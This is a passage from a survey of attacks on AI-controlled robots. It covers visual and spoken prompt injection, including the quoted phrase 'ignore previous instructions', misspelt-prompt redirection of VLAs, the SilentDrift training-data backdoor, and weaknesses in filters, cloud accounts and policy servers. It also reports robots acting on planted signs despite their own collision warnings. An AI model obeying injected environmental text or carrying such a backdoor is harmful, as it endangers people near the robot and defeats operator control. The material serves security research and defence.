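| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL looks more resistant, but it made many more mistakes when no sign was present. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better ability to read text, so a more capable model may be easier to attack this way. The robot-car figures are based on the commands the model chose for each photograph, so they are not collision rates.

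Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing test with GPT-4o, a well-chosen phrase in plain black and white worked 25.5% of the time, while a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time. Combining a well-chosen phrase with optimised colours raised the success rate to 72.8% on the pictures used in the search. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

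The model's explanations resemble the mismatch between words and actions in BadRobot. GPT-4o detected the vehicle ahead and generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and generated a command to proceed.

Text can affect a robot without being phrased as an order. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes the Shawshank benchmark, in which cues in the surroundings lead a robot into hazardous behaviour without an explicit malicious instruction. These attacks succeeded 2.5 times as often as BadRobot's.

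UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the CHAI researchers now plan to explore ways for robots to authenticate the written instructions they see. This would differ from authenticating the user because the robot would have to check the sign itself. Robots also need to use ordinary, unauthenticated signs, such as "wet floor", as information without treating them as orders from their operator.

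### Injection through vision, sound and false obstacles

Dorzhiev compared several routes into one simulated robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3 running ROS 2. An attack succeeded if the robot went to zone B instead of zone A, where it was supposed to go. Dorzhiev tested five language models with three kinds of injected text, with 100 runs for each combination. One was a direct instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The other two imitated the formatting that software uses to separate system messages from user messages.

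Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3n with about 4 billion obeyed all three texts every time. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion never obeyed the outright order, but always obeyed the two that imitated formatting. A larger model was therefore not necessarily safer. Dorzhiev suspects that safety training teaches some models to recognise phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" but not to treat the source as untrusted.

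DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most recent of the five, obeyed the three texts in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. In a first trial of only five runs, it had obeyed the third text every time, which is a good reason to distrust small samples, including RoboPAIR's five attempts per task. The 61% may be too low, because 15% of those runs timed out while waiting for the model and Dorzhiev counted them as failures. Repeating one sentence a hundred times shows how reliably that sentence works, but other sentences may do better or worse.

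A text-recognition program correctly read the injected words from all five test images, including a blurred one. Dorzhiev also generated spoken versions of the attacks and transcribed them with Whisper, a speech recogniser. One transcript had a word error rate of 91.7%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still identified the intended destination and followed the command in 29 of 30 runs. The other two spoken attacks worked every time. A stranger can therefore give a robot commands through an open microphone even if its app has a strong login.

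In the remaining route, the attacker used a program to publish false LiDAR distances instead of sending words. The robot's own software turned the distances into a written description of the surroundings and put it in the model's prompt. Invented obstacles made the robot turn or stop in all 90 runs. In one version, the robot stopped even though the description showed a clear way ahead and obstacles only in the other seven directions.

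This attack requires access to the robot's internal message channels, and an attacker with that access could usually send commands straight to the wheels. Dorzhiev argues that false distances are harder to notice than direct commands, because the model issues a normal command for the scene described to it and the robot appears in the logs to be reacting sensibly to an obstacle. False sensor readings can mislead a conventional controller in the same way. ROS 2's optional security features would help, unlike user authentication, because they prevent unauthorised programs from publishing sensor data.

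### Black Hat 2026: a robot dog that took orders from its surroundings

In August 2026, a team called BT6 showed similar attacks on a physical Unitree Go2 at the Black Hat USA conference, calling the technique "kinetic prompt injection". *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on BT6's slides, describes the demonstrations. BT6 used the Go2 with two of Google's planners, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and reached them only through the robot's standard camera and microphone, without breaking into its controller, stealing a login or changing its firmware.

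In one experiment, people near the robot spoke phrases that became part of the model's context, and the robot could then choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the phrases. In another experiment, BT6 showed the camera a QR code with an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably.

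BT6 distinguish three results of such attacks. The robot may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules. It may in effect take its commands from the attacker's context instead of the operator. It may also ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later commands because of earlier input. This third result matters most in an emergency, because the robot may not obey a command to stop. A stop button that bypasses the model would not have this weakness.

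The demonstration shows that the attack works on real hardware with a planner that Google released only in July 2026, but Antipov does not report the success rate or the number of attempts. BT6 also analysed the Go2's firmware and found a built-in skill called "attack_people", a command that disables obstacle avoidance, and more conventional network flaws.

*Skynet Starter Kit*, an earlier talk on Unitree's humanoid robots, showed an attack that went beyond controlling movement. The speakers jailbroke the language-model agent on the robot with a single spoken or typed sentence, then used it to gain the highest level of access to the robot's computer. Once an agent can run software, a successful prompt may give an attacker everything a conventional break-in would.

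### Prompts that seem to keep the task

The attacks described so far use words that a careful person could recognise as an order or a trick, but the text used to attack a VLA can look like nonsense and need not mention harm. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes an attack that uses the model's internal gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output, to find a string of text that produces a chosen movement. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, such text can make commonly used VLAs perform any action in their range, and the effect often lasts as the scene changes.

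Most tasks, however, take more than one movement. To put a bowl somewhere, the arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry, align and let go. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for prompts that change where the bowl ends up but still read as the original instruction. In their example, the user wants the bowl on the stove, but the robot puts it on the plate because of a stray letter in the word "stove", the only change to the prompt. The altered prompt is not allowed to mention the plate or contain any correction.

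Their search compares the movements the VLA would make in a given scene under the original instruction, the attacker's real wish and a slightly altered prompt. It ranks altered prompts higher when their movements are closer to those the attacker wants. It then runs the best prompts from start to finish and adds the new camera images to its data, because each movement changes what the robot sees next.

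The team also derived a limit on how far the robot can end up from the attacker's intended result:

$$D \le c\,\left(g^{N-1} m_1 + g^{N-2} m_2 + \dots + g\, m_{N-1} + m_N\right)$$

$D$ is the distance, after $N$ rounds, between the robot's state and the state it would have reached by following the attacker's wish directly. $m_1$ is the difference between the two movements in the first round, $m_2$ is the difference in the second, and so on. $c$ is the most that a difference in movement can shift the state, and $g$ is the largest factor by which an existing gap can grow in one round. With $g = 1.1$ and 20 rounds, a difference in the first round counts about six times as much as one in the last, so an attacker gains most by getting the early movements right.

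In simulation, Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected nine VLAs, with success rates from 82.8% for VLA-0 to 97.5% for π0.5. Seven of the nine rates were above 90%. The attack prompts differed from the originals by only 3.4 characters on average. An attack counted as a success only if the robot failed the user's task and completed the attacker's. The rates include only episodes in which the robot could do both tasks when asked plainly, so they measure how often the attack redirects a competent robot.

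The researchers also traced the effect inside π0.5. When they restored the model's internal values for the misspelled destination word to those for the correct spelling, the movements towards the attacker's target disappeared. Restoring the values for words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect. On a real six-jointed SO-100 arm, altered prompts also made success on the original task collapse.

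To prepare the attack, the attacker must query the VLA many times and run trials in the same scene. The team admit that assuming this much access may overestimate what someone could do to a locked-down product. The altered sentence must also reach the robot, either because someone changes a command in transit or because a user copies the sentence from elsewhere. In the second case, a rightful user sends it from a genuine account, so neither a login nor a message authentication code would detect the attack. The attacker does not have to tamper with the model's training in advance, as they would to plant a trigger word.

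### How well input filters work

An input filter examines an instruction before the robot's model acts on it. The simplest kind is a warning to the model. Zhang, Kong and colleagues told GPT-4o that the instruction might come from an attacker and asked it to judge each input before choosing a movement. They report an overall improvement of about 30.8%, but this figure combines changes in attack detection, task performance, response time and text use, so it is not the share of attacks that the warning stopped.

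Dorzhiev built a two-stage filter. The first stage checks for suspicious words and formatting, and blocks any message that names both zones. It passes other suspicious messages to a second language model, which classifies them as malicious or not. The filter stopped every attack it was designed for and blocked none of 20 harmless commands. Against 19 disguised attacks, repeated 30 times each, it failed in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%).

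That average makes the filter look stronger than it is. Two of the disguised attacks caused all the failures, one by using a synonym missing from the word list and the other by breaking up the spelling. They succeeded in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials, and an attacker who found either one could keep using it. The second model never received them because the first stage had marked both as clean. The rule about naming both zones stopped many of the other attacks, but it would also block ordinary commands such as "take this from zone A to zone B".

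Wang and colleagues tested filters built on trained models. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard each use one model to classify an input as safe or unsafe, while MADRA has several language-model agents debate the input. Each filter checked the input before GPT-4o began planning, and the table gives averages over five jailbreak attacks.

| Filter | Attacks that passed the filter | Harmful outcome in the simulator |
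|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 54.5% | 28.6% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 33.1% | 19.7% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 64.1% | 32.4% |
| MADRA, text only | 22.1% | 13.4% |

Every filter reduced harm, but even with the best of them, more than one attempt in eight still ended in harm. Giving a filter the camera image made it worse, possibly because a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous request look normal. This is a problem for robots because whether a command is harmful often depends on the scene. MADRA's debate also took about 10 seconds per task, while the single models took less than one. A different guardrail, which checks each planned action, cut harmful outcomes to 5.8% but also blocked 91% of safe instructions.

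Against prompts with small spelling changes, cleaning up the text works better than looking for bad intent. Without any clean-up, Puthumanaillam and colleagues' attack on π0.5 succeeded 95.1% of the time in one set of tasks. Standardising the character codes cut this only to 92.4%, while removing punctuation cut it to 58.3% and correcting the spelling to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the closest entry on a list of approved tasks cut it to 7.4%, and the robot kept 94.2% of its normal success rate. However, the robot can then do only what is on the list, which removes much of the reason for controlling it with ordinary language. The list also doesn't protect against a sign in the camera's view, because the sign isn't part of the typed instruction.

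## 2024 to 2026: takeover through accounts, company servers and policy servers

An attacker who can log in as a robot's owner can control it without tricking its model with a sign or a misspelt word. Most home robots connect to their maker's servers over the internet, and the owner's phone app sends commands through those servers. If the servers treat a stranger as the owner, the stranger can do whatever the owner can. From 2024 to 2026, outsiders gained this kind of access to vacuum cleaners, toys and walking robots, mostly through mistakes that website developers have known about for decades.

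### Ecovacs: stolen passwords and a PIN that only the app checked

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in several American cities. A lawyer in Minnesota told the Australian broadcaster ABC that racist insults had come from his vacuum's speaker while someone used its camera and remote control. In Los Angeles, another vacuum chased its owner's dog. The total number affected is unknown.

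Ecovacs attributed the attacks to credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other websites. The camera and remote control also required a PIN, but researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked it, not the server or the robot. An attacker using different software could therefore skip the PIN. Ecovacs said it had fixed this flaw, and after the attacks it promised X2 owners a further security update for November 2024. In August 2024, Giese and Luedtke described a separate flaw that let an attacker take over Ecovacs robots by Bluetooth from up to 130 metres away.

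The Ecovacs intruders used their access to harass the owners. In the later cases, researchers found the flaws and reported them.

### DJI: one token for about 7,000 vacuums

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and wrote an app that communicated with them in the same way. To connect, the app presented a security token, data meant to prove that he owned that one vacuum. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

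Azdoufal could open the vacuums' live camera feeds, switch on their microphones and assemble floor plans of strangers' homes. In a live demonstration for a reporter from *The Verge* (2026), thousands of vacuums sent data every three seconds, including their serial numbers and the rooms they were cleaning. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) adds that he located a *Verge* journalist's vacuum from its 14-digit serial number. From another country, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate map of the home.

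These demonstrations involved watching and listening. Azdoufal could probably also have moved the vacuums, because he had written the app to drive one and *The Verge* wrote that they treated him "like their boss". He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI then deployed a fix automatically and told owners, in a statement in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, that they did not have to do anything.

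### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation decides what that person may do, which for a robot owner mainly means which robots they may watch and command. A server should accept a request from user $u$ for robot $r$ only if both checks succeed:

$$\text{accept}(u, r) = \text{genuine}(u) \;\text{and}\; \text{permitted}(u, r)$$

The server accepted a valid token for one vacuum as valid for thousands of others. Azdoufal's token was genuine, and the server was right to accept it for his own vacuum. It should have refused his request for the journalist's vacuum because he had no permission to use that robot.

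In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh calls this an "authentication flaw", and people often use "authentication" that loosely. The difference between authentication and authorization matters when a company chooses a remedy. A longer password or a code sent to the owner's phone would have made it harder to impersonate Azdoufal, but he was not impersonating anyone. Encryption would not have helped either, because the servers treated him as a legitimate recipient of the data.

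The two kinds of failure also differ in scale. An attacker who guesses one Ecovacs owner's password gains access only to that owner's robots, but if a company's server doesn't check who owns a robot, an attacker with one ordinary account can gain access to the whole fleet.

Shark's robot vacuums had a similar weakness. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that each vacuum identified itself to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate. The certificates correctly identified the vacuums, but Shark had given them far too broad a set of permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and used it to control another he had bought. On models with the right hardware, he could see the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

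Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud. About 674,000 of those devices sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature, which suggests how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, though tokay0 did not try to control them. Shark fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used it.

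The Ecovacs, DJI and Shark vacuums steer with conventional navigation software, and none of these takeovers depended on a language model in the robot.

### Energize Lab: changing what a toy's language model says

Eiliko, a small companion robot from Energize Lab, uses a language model to talk to its owner. In October 2026, *The Verge* reported that Azdoufal had gained access to what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet of 68,000 Eilikos. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he could read 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 profiles of children. The service analysed conversations to record users' personalities, relationships and jobs. One profile described a woman who "has difficulty trusting family members" and felt isolated, information that would be useful to a fraudster.

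A reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes to test whether new conversations were also exposed. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. In it, the reporter asked whether the toy shared what it heard, and the toy replied that the reporter's secrets were safe.

Azdoufal could also write to the service. He changed the memory stored for the reporter's Eiliko and how its language model responded. According to TechSpot, the toy then used the wrong name for the reporter, argued that the Earth is flat and made up a fatal car crash involving the reporter's parents. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once.

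A filter on the user's speech would miss this form of command hijacking, because the attacker's words enter through the robot's stored memory and settings. The model's safety training stopped only some of the harm. The altered toy still warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car and avoided endorsing a false claim about vaccines.

Boero (2026), in *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, also reports that the researcher remotely hijacked the toy's personality. The demonstrations show that an outsider could read and change data belonging to robots he did not own, which the service should have prevented whatever the precise fault was. They changed only the toy's speech, so they do not show that he could have taken over a larger robot's movements. The reporter had agreed to the test, and the published accounts describe no criminal use. Energize Lab would not answer questions about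 the exposure, and it is unclear whether the company has fixed the flaws.

### Unitree: radio range, local networks and the cloud

Unitree makes robot dogs and humanoids that can walk into people or objects, so a hijacked one is potentially more dangerous than a hijacked vacuum. An attack over Bluetooth requires a person or another compromised robot to be nearby, while an attack through a cloud service can come from anywhere.

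| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What went wrong | What Unitree did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote-access tunnel, March 2025 | An internet connection and the tunnel service's key | The key gave access to robots regardless of who owned them | Shut down the tunnel |
| Go2, G1, H1 and B2 Wi-Fi set-up, September 2025 | Bluetooth range | Every robot used the same key, and a Wi-Fi setting could contain a command | Announced fixes |
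| Go2 internal messages, February 2026 | A connection to the robot's network | The robot ran programs from unauthenticated messages | Probably won't fix the EDU version |
| Go2 phone app, February 2026 | Access to programs stored in the app | The robot ran altered programs | Released firmware 1.1.13 |
| G1 EDU Bluetooth, August 2026 | Bluetooth range and a Unitree account | The cloud gave out other owners' keys, and the set-up software had a memory error | Added an ownership check and released new firmware |

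The Go1 tunnel was an undocumented service that allowed remote control through a third-party cloud. It is the clearest Unitree case of a takeover that did not require the attacker to be near the robot.

The September 2025 flaw was in the feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi using network details the owner sends over Bluetooth. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that an attacker could put a command in those details and trigger it by making the Wi-Fi service restart. A second entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-60250*, records that all four models used the same fixed key to decrypt Bluetooth messages, so anyone who learned the key from one robot could send messages the others would accept. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how a compromised robot could then attack others within range.

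*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes the two Go2 flaws of February 2026, which Laflamme found with another researcher, Ruikai. Neither attack started with Bluetooth or Unitree's cloud. On the first firmware version they tested, any device that could reach the robot's internal message channels could send it a Python program, which the robot ran with full control of its computer. Unitree had hidden those channels in a later version, but the researchers reached the same vulnerable code by altering the ready-made action programs in the owner's Android app. They set both attacks to start when someone pressed a button on the robot's physical controller, so the planted program could run again later.

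Unitree's security team replied within a day, reproduced both attacks and tightened its checks on programs that people share through its marketplace. Laflamme does not expect a fix for the first flaw in the EDU version, which is for education and research, because those customers need that kind of access to program their robots. Owners of the EDU version have to protect the network around the robot.

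The G1 EDU attack needed both Bluetooth and the cloud. A nearby attacker could start exchanging set-up messages with the humanoid over Bluetooth without pairing, but needed a secret key to go further. Unitree's cloud gave the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could send an overlong Wi-Fi setting that overwrote part of the robot's memory, and so take full control of the computer that runs its movement, cameras and speakers.

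VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* says attackers needed no "pairing or credentials", which is true of the robot's own login, but the demonstrated way to attack a stranger's robot required a Unitree account. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026. The check stops new requests for other people's keys, but an attacker who already had a key could still use it on a robot with the old firmware. Laflamme says firmware 1.5.5.0, released on September 1, reportedly blocks the attack, though he has not verified this. He also showed that one G1 could pass the attack to another, but he tested this with only two robots in one room.

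Some Unitree robots use language models, including the Go2 that Robey and colleagues jailbroke and the humanoid in *Skynet Starter Kit*. The flaws in the table give an attacker access to the robot or its computer whether or not the model misreads an instruction, so a model that refused every harmful request would not stop the attack.

### How common such flaws are

Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has described similar failures in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch its cameras and steer it. A modified app could join a live session unnoticed, and an attacker intercepting the connection between the operator and the robot could stop the operator from regaining control. In early December 2026, the agency's advisory listed no fix.

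A group linked to the DEF CON hacking conference launched a database of robot flaws on December 2, 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of its 255 robot-specific entries (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. Of the 255 entries, 127 (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of entries about AI software. The group judged from the records, without attacking the robots, that 81 could seriously affect physical safety.

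These percentages cover only published flaws, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of robots is vulnerable. A popular robot may have ten entries because many people have examined it, while an obscure robot with the same flaws may have none.

### LeRobot: a policy server that ran code hidden in its data

The flaw most relevant to robots controlled by VLAs was in the policy server of LeRobot, the open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends the server for slow VLAs such as π0 and SmolVLA.

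Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* describes a server that starts without a model. When the robot connects, it specifies the model to use and settings such as the number of movements per reply, which is 50 by default. The robot then sends observations, and the server returns action chunks.

According to NIST's entry for CVE-2026-25874, this connection had no authentication or encryption in versions up to 0.5.1. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could pose as a robot and send it messages. This would have been a serious weakness even if the server had treated those messages only as data.

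But LeRobot read the messages with pickle, a tool in the Python programming language that converts objects in memory into bytes and back. A pickle can contain instructions to call functions, which Python carries out while it rebuilds the object. A message that was supposed to contain a camera image could therefore contain a command for the server's operating system. LeRobot checked that one kind of message had produced the right type of object, but only after rebuilding the object. By then, any hidden command had already run, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* explains.

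The robot also used pickle to read the server's replies. An attacker who controlled the server, or got a robot to connect to a malicious one, could send a reply that ran code on the robot's computer. The attacker might then be able to change any speed or force limits set in ordinary software on that computer.

VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and credits Valentin Lobstein with finding it. The security company Resecurity warned that an attacker could also steal passwords and model files or move on to other machines, because AI servers often have extensive access to a company's network.

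### Why one flaw exposes commands, outputs and weights

A policy server has to hold the instruction, the images, the weights and the resulting movement commands in memory at some point, so code running with the server program's privileges can interfere at any stage.

| What the attacker changes | When | Example with the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | After it arrives, before the model reads it | "Put the cup on the shelf" becomes "put the cup on the stove" |
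| The movements | After the model chooses them, before the server sends them | The gripper opens while the cup is in the air |
| The weights | While they are in memory or stored on disk | The robot handles most objects normally but drops cups |

The first two changes last only as long as the attacker keeps making them. A change to the stored weights could remain after the attacker has left and the operator has restarted the server. If several robots share the server, the change would affect every robot that uses the same model.

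An attacker who is already running code on the server could still change the instruction or the movements, even if the connection is encrypted and the weight file is protected. SecureLayer7's demonstration only ran a harmless command on a test server, so the examples in the table are inferred from how a policy server works, not from measured attacks on an arm.

The robot sends the server a message specifying which model to load, but the server did not check who sent it. In principle, a stranger could therefore also have requested a different model with an ordinary message that contained no hidden code.

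### The reports, the reply and version 0.6.0

LeRobot had an earlier, smaller authentication problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10772* (September 2025) describes missing authentication in a component for controlling a robot remotely. An attacker had to be on the local network to exploit it. The developers did not reply to the person who reported it.

A researcher using the name "chenpinji" reported the policy-server flaw in December 2025. In January 2026, the LeRobot team acknowledged the risk and said the experimental code needed to be almost entirely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said security in deployment had not been a strong focus because LeRobot had been "primarily a research and prototyping tool". He promised more attention to security as people started using LeRobot in production, The Hacker News reported.

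The explanation is plausible for an arm on a student's desk. Hugging Face's instructions start the server so that it accepts connections only from the same computer. But they also describe running the server on a separate machine, which is the main reason to have a policy server, and they don't mention authentication or encryption for that case.

The developers also had reason to know that pickle was dangerous. They had added comments to suppress a security checker's warnings about it, and Lobstein pointed out that Hugging Face had itself created a safer format for model weights because of pickle's risks.

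The flaw entered the public catalogue in April 2026, with a fix planned for version 0.6.0. Hugging Face released that version on July 7, but its announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), does not mention the flaw or a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a database entry updated nine days later, lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version but does not name a fixed one. This is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but does not confirm it, because the entry may just repeat the version range from the original report.

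There is also no confirmed attack on a robot using this flaw. *CVE-2026-25874*, an entry on the vulnerability-tracking site Exploit Intel, cites an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that a working demonstration exists and that attackers could automate the attack. The entry also gives a statistical forecast of about a 0.1% chance that the flaw would be exploited in the wild over the following 30 days. The number of exposed LeRobot servers is unknown, and the project's nearly 24,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub measure interest in the software, not the number of robots in use.

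The proposed fix replaces pickle with formats that cannot carry executable instructions. This would stop the hidden code from running, but as SecureLayer7 describes it, the fix changes only the data format. Without authentication, a stranger who can reach the server could still send it observations and request movements, and without protection for the connection, someone on the network could still alter the movement commands on their way to the robot.

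## 2025 and 2026: changing messages between the model and the motors

Someone who can alter the messages between a model and a robot can change the robot's movements without breaking into either one. Bonaci and colleagues did this in 2015 to a surgical robot operated by a person. In 2025, another team did it to a vacuum cleaner that received its commands from ChatGPT.

### A vacuum cleaner connected to ChatGPT

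Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, built their robot in three phases, starting with a command-line simulation of the exchange between robot and model, then a tabletop set-up, and finally a commercial vacuum fitted with a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. The Pi connected the robot to ChatGPT, and a program called YOLO recognised objects in camera images. The robot and the model exchanged messages in JSON, a text format that labels every value, so anyone who intercepts a message can easily see which value to change.

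The attacker in the study can intercept these messages, alter them and insert new ones. Huang and colleagues call this a gray-box attacker, meaning someone who may know which model and programming interface a robot uses but cannot reach its motor controllers or hardware safety filters.

Shaikh and colleagues evaluated four attacks. Two changed the prompt on its way to the model, and two changed the model's output on its way back. They tested the attacks with ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. Between them, the attacks bypassed the robot's safety protocols, overrode its motor commands and gave its users false feedback, which led to unsafe behaviour.

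A prompt attack works only if the model acts on the altered text, so the choice of model can affect the result. If an attacker deleted a chair from the list of detected objects, for example, the model would have to plan as if the floor were clear for the attack to work. An output attack begins after the model has answered, so the choice of model makes no difference. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, but an attacker in the same position could replace a newer model's answer just as easily.

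### What encryption would have stopped

The threat model assumes that the attacker already has access to the messages, so the study shows what an attacker can do with that access but not how hard it is to get.

Programs normally connect to ChatGPT over TLS. The client checks a certificate that proves the server's identity, and the two then encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. If the Pi does this correctly, a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network cannot read the JSON or change it unnoticed. TLS with a correct certificate check would therefore have prevented all four attacks if the attacker controlled only the network between the Pi and ChatGPT.

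The protection fails if the robot's software trusts a false certificate or skips the certificate check, as developers sometimes allow during testing. Nagaraja and colleagues list certificate manipulation and corruption of the internet's address directory as ways to redirect a robot's requests to an impostor model. TLS also ends at the Pi, so malicious software there could change the messages after decryption, and the link from the Pi to the vacuum's motors needs its own protection.

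### When "stop" becomes "continue"

Huang and colleagues illustrate output tampering with a robot vacuum. The model returns the command `stop_cleaning()`, but the attacker replaces it with `continue_cleaning()` before it reaches the motors. The robot's software accepts the new command because it is in the right format and calls a function that the robot has. The vacuum keeps cleaning even though the user wanted it to stop.

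Better safety training would not have helped in this case, because the model's answer was already safe. BadRobot exploited a different failure, in which the model itself listed harmful actions while refusing in words. A second model reviewing answers in the cloud would not help against an interceptor either, because it would approve the stop command before the attacker removed it. A check can catch the substitution only if it runs after the last point the attacker can reach, which usually means on the robot.

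Another experiment showed the same gap between a model's defences and those of the software around it. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the Reachy Mini Lite, a small robot that talks through a cloud-hosted language model. The model resisted all 11 of their handwritten prompt injections. They then changed the model's standing instructions through a settings interface that required no login, and the robot began answering in French and in Spanish. This worked both from the robot's host computer and from another device on the same network. The change took less than two seconds and survived a restart.

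The new instructions were harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse them. A harmful standing instruction would still have had to get past the model's safety training. Replacing the model's answer avoids that training because the replaced answer never goes back to the model. Akingbola and colleagues also searched 59 public code repositories for similar robot software. Of the 11 genuine applications whose source code they could verify, 10 had the same lack of authentication. They treat this as evidence of a habit among developers and do not use it to estimate how many commercial products are vulnerable.

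### False status reports

An interceptor can also change what the robot reports. The owner's phone could show that the vacuum has stopped while it is still cleaning. An owner who is at work, and can't hear the motor, would have only that report. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that such a message removes the human safeguard, because it hides behaviour that a person would otherwise correct, as the Raven II's operators did.

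An attacker may also send false reports to the model. In the architecture that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, the robot reports the outcome of each action to the edge server, which uses it to plan the next one. An attacker could report that the robot had avoided an obstacle when it had not, and the server would then plan the next movement from the wrong position. If the server stores malicious content in its session memory, that content can influence later plans after the attacker has gone. These conclusions come from a threat analysis, not an experiment, but Shaikh and colleagues did deliver false feedback to users.

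Experiments on tampered messages are still rare. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and other embodied agents up to August 2026 and found that researchers had studied networks and middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's parts, comparatively little. They warn that the number of papers measures research interest and is a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

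### SilentDrift: small errors that add up

An attacker can reverse a command by replacing "stop" with "continue". A VLA outputs a table of numbers, and the attacker can do damage by changing each one slightly.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, studied VLAs whose movements are relative, such as "2 mm forward from here". If an attacker adds $\delta_i$ to movement $i$ of a chunk with $K$ movements, the error at the end is the sum:

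$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i$$

An extra 1 mm at each of 50 steps moves the hand 50 mm off course. If the model instead gave absolute positions, a 1 mm error would stay 1 mm, because each position would replace the one before. New images after every movement would also keep the error small, but sending movements in chunks delays that feedback.

In SilentDrift, the attacker plants a backdoor by adding edited recordings to the model's training data, without altering any message. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Xu and colleagues edited one recording per task, about 2% of the data. In each edited recording, a small red dot appears in the camera image once the robot's hand comes within 15 cm of the target object, and the recorded movements then drift to one side. A model trained on these recordings learns to drift whenever the dot appears.

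A constant sideways addition would cause a sudden jump in speed, which a monitor could notice. The team therefore increased the addition gradually along a curve:

$$S(\tau) = 6\tau^5 - 15\tau^4 + 10\tau^3$$

$\tau$ runs from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end, and the curve rises from 0 to 1 without a jump in speed or acceleration at the start. In the paper's formula, however, the addition is largest when the attack ends, so a monitor might detect a jump there if the robot were still moving. Some robots average overlapping chunks to smooth out jitter. This weakens random errors, which partly cancel, but hardly affects a drift in a constant direction.

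Xu and colleagues tested two VLAs in LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks for a robot arm.

| Model | Success before poisoning | Success after poisoning, no red dot | Share of that success lost when the dot appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

The poisoned VLA-Adapter thus completed about 6% of its tasks with the dot in view. Any failed task counted as a successful attack, so the robot did not have to reach a place the attacker had chosen. A buyer who tested either model without the trigger would have seen almost no loss of performance.

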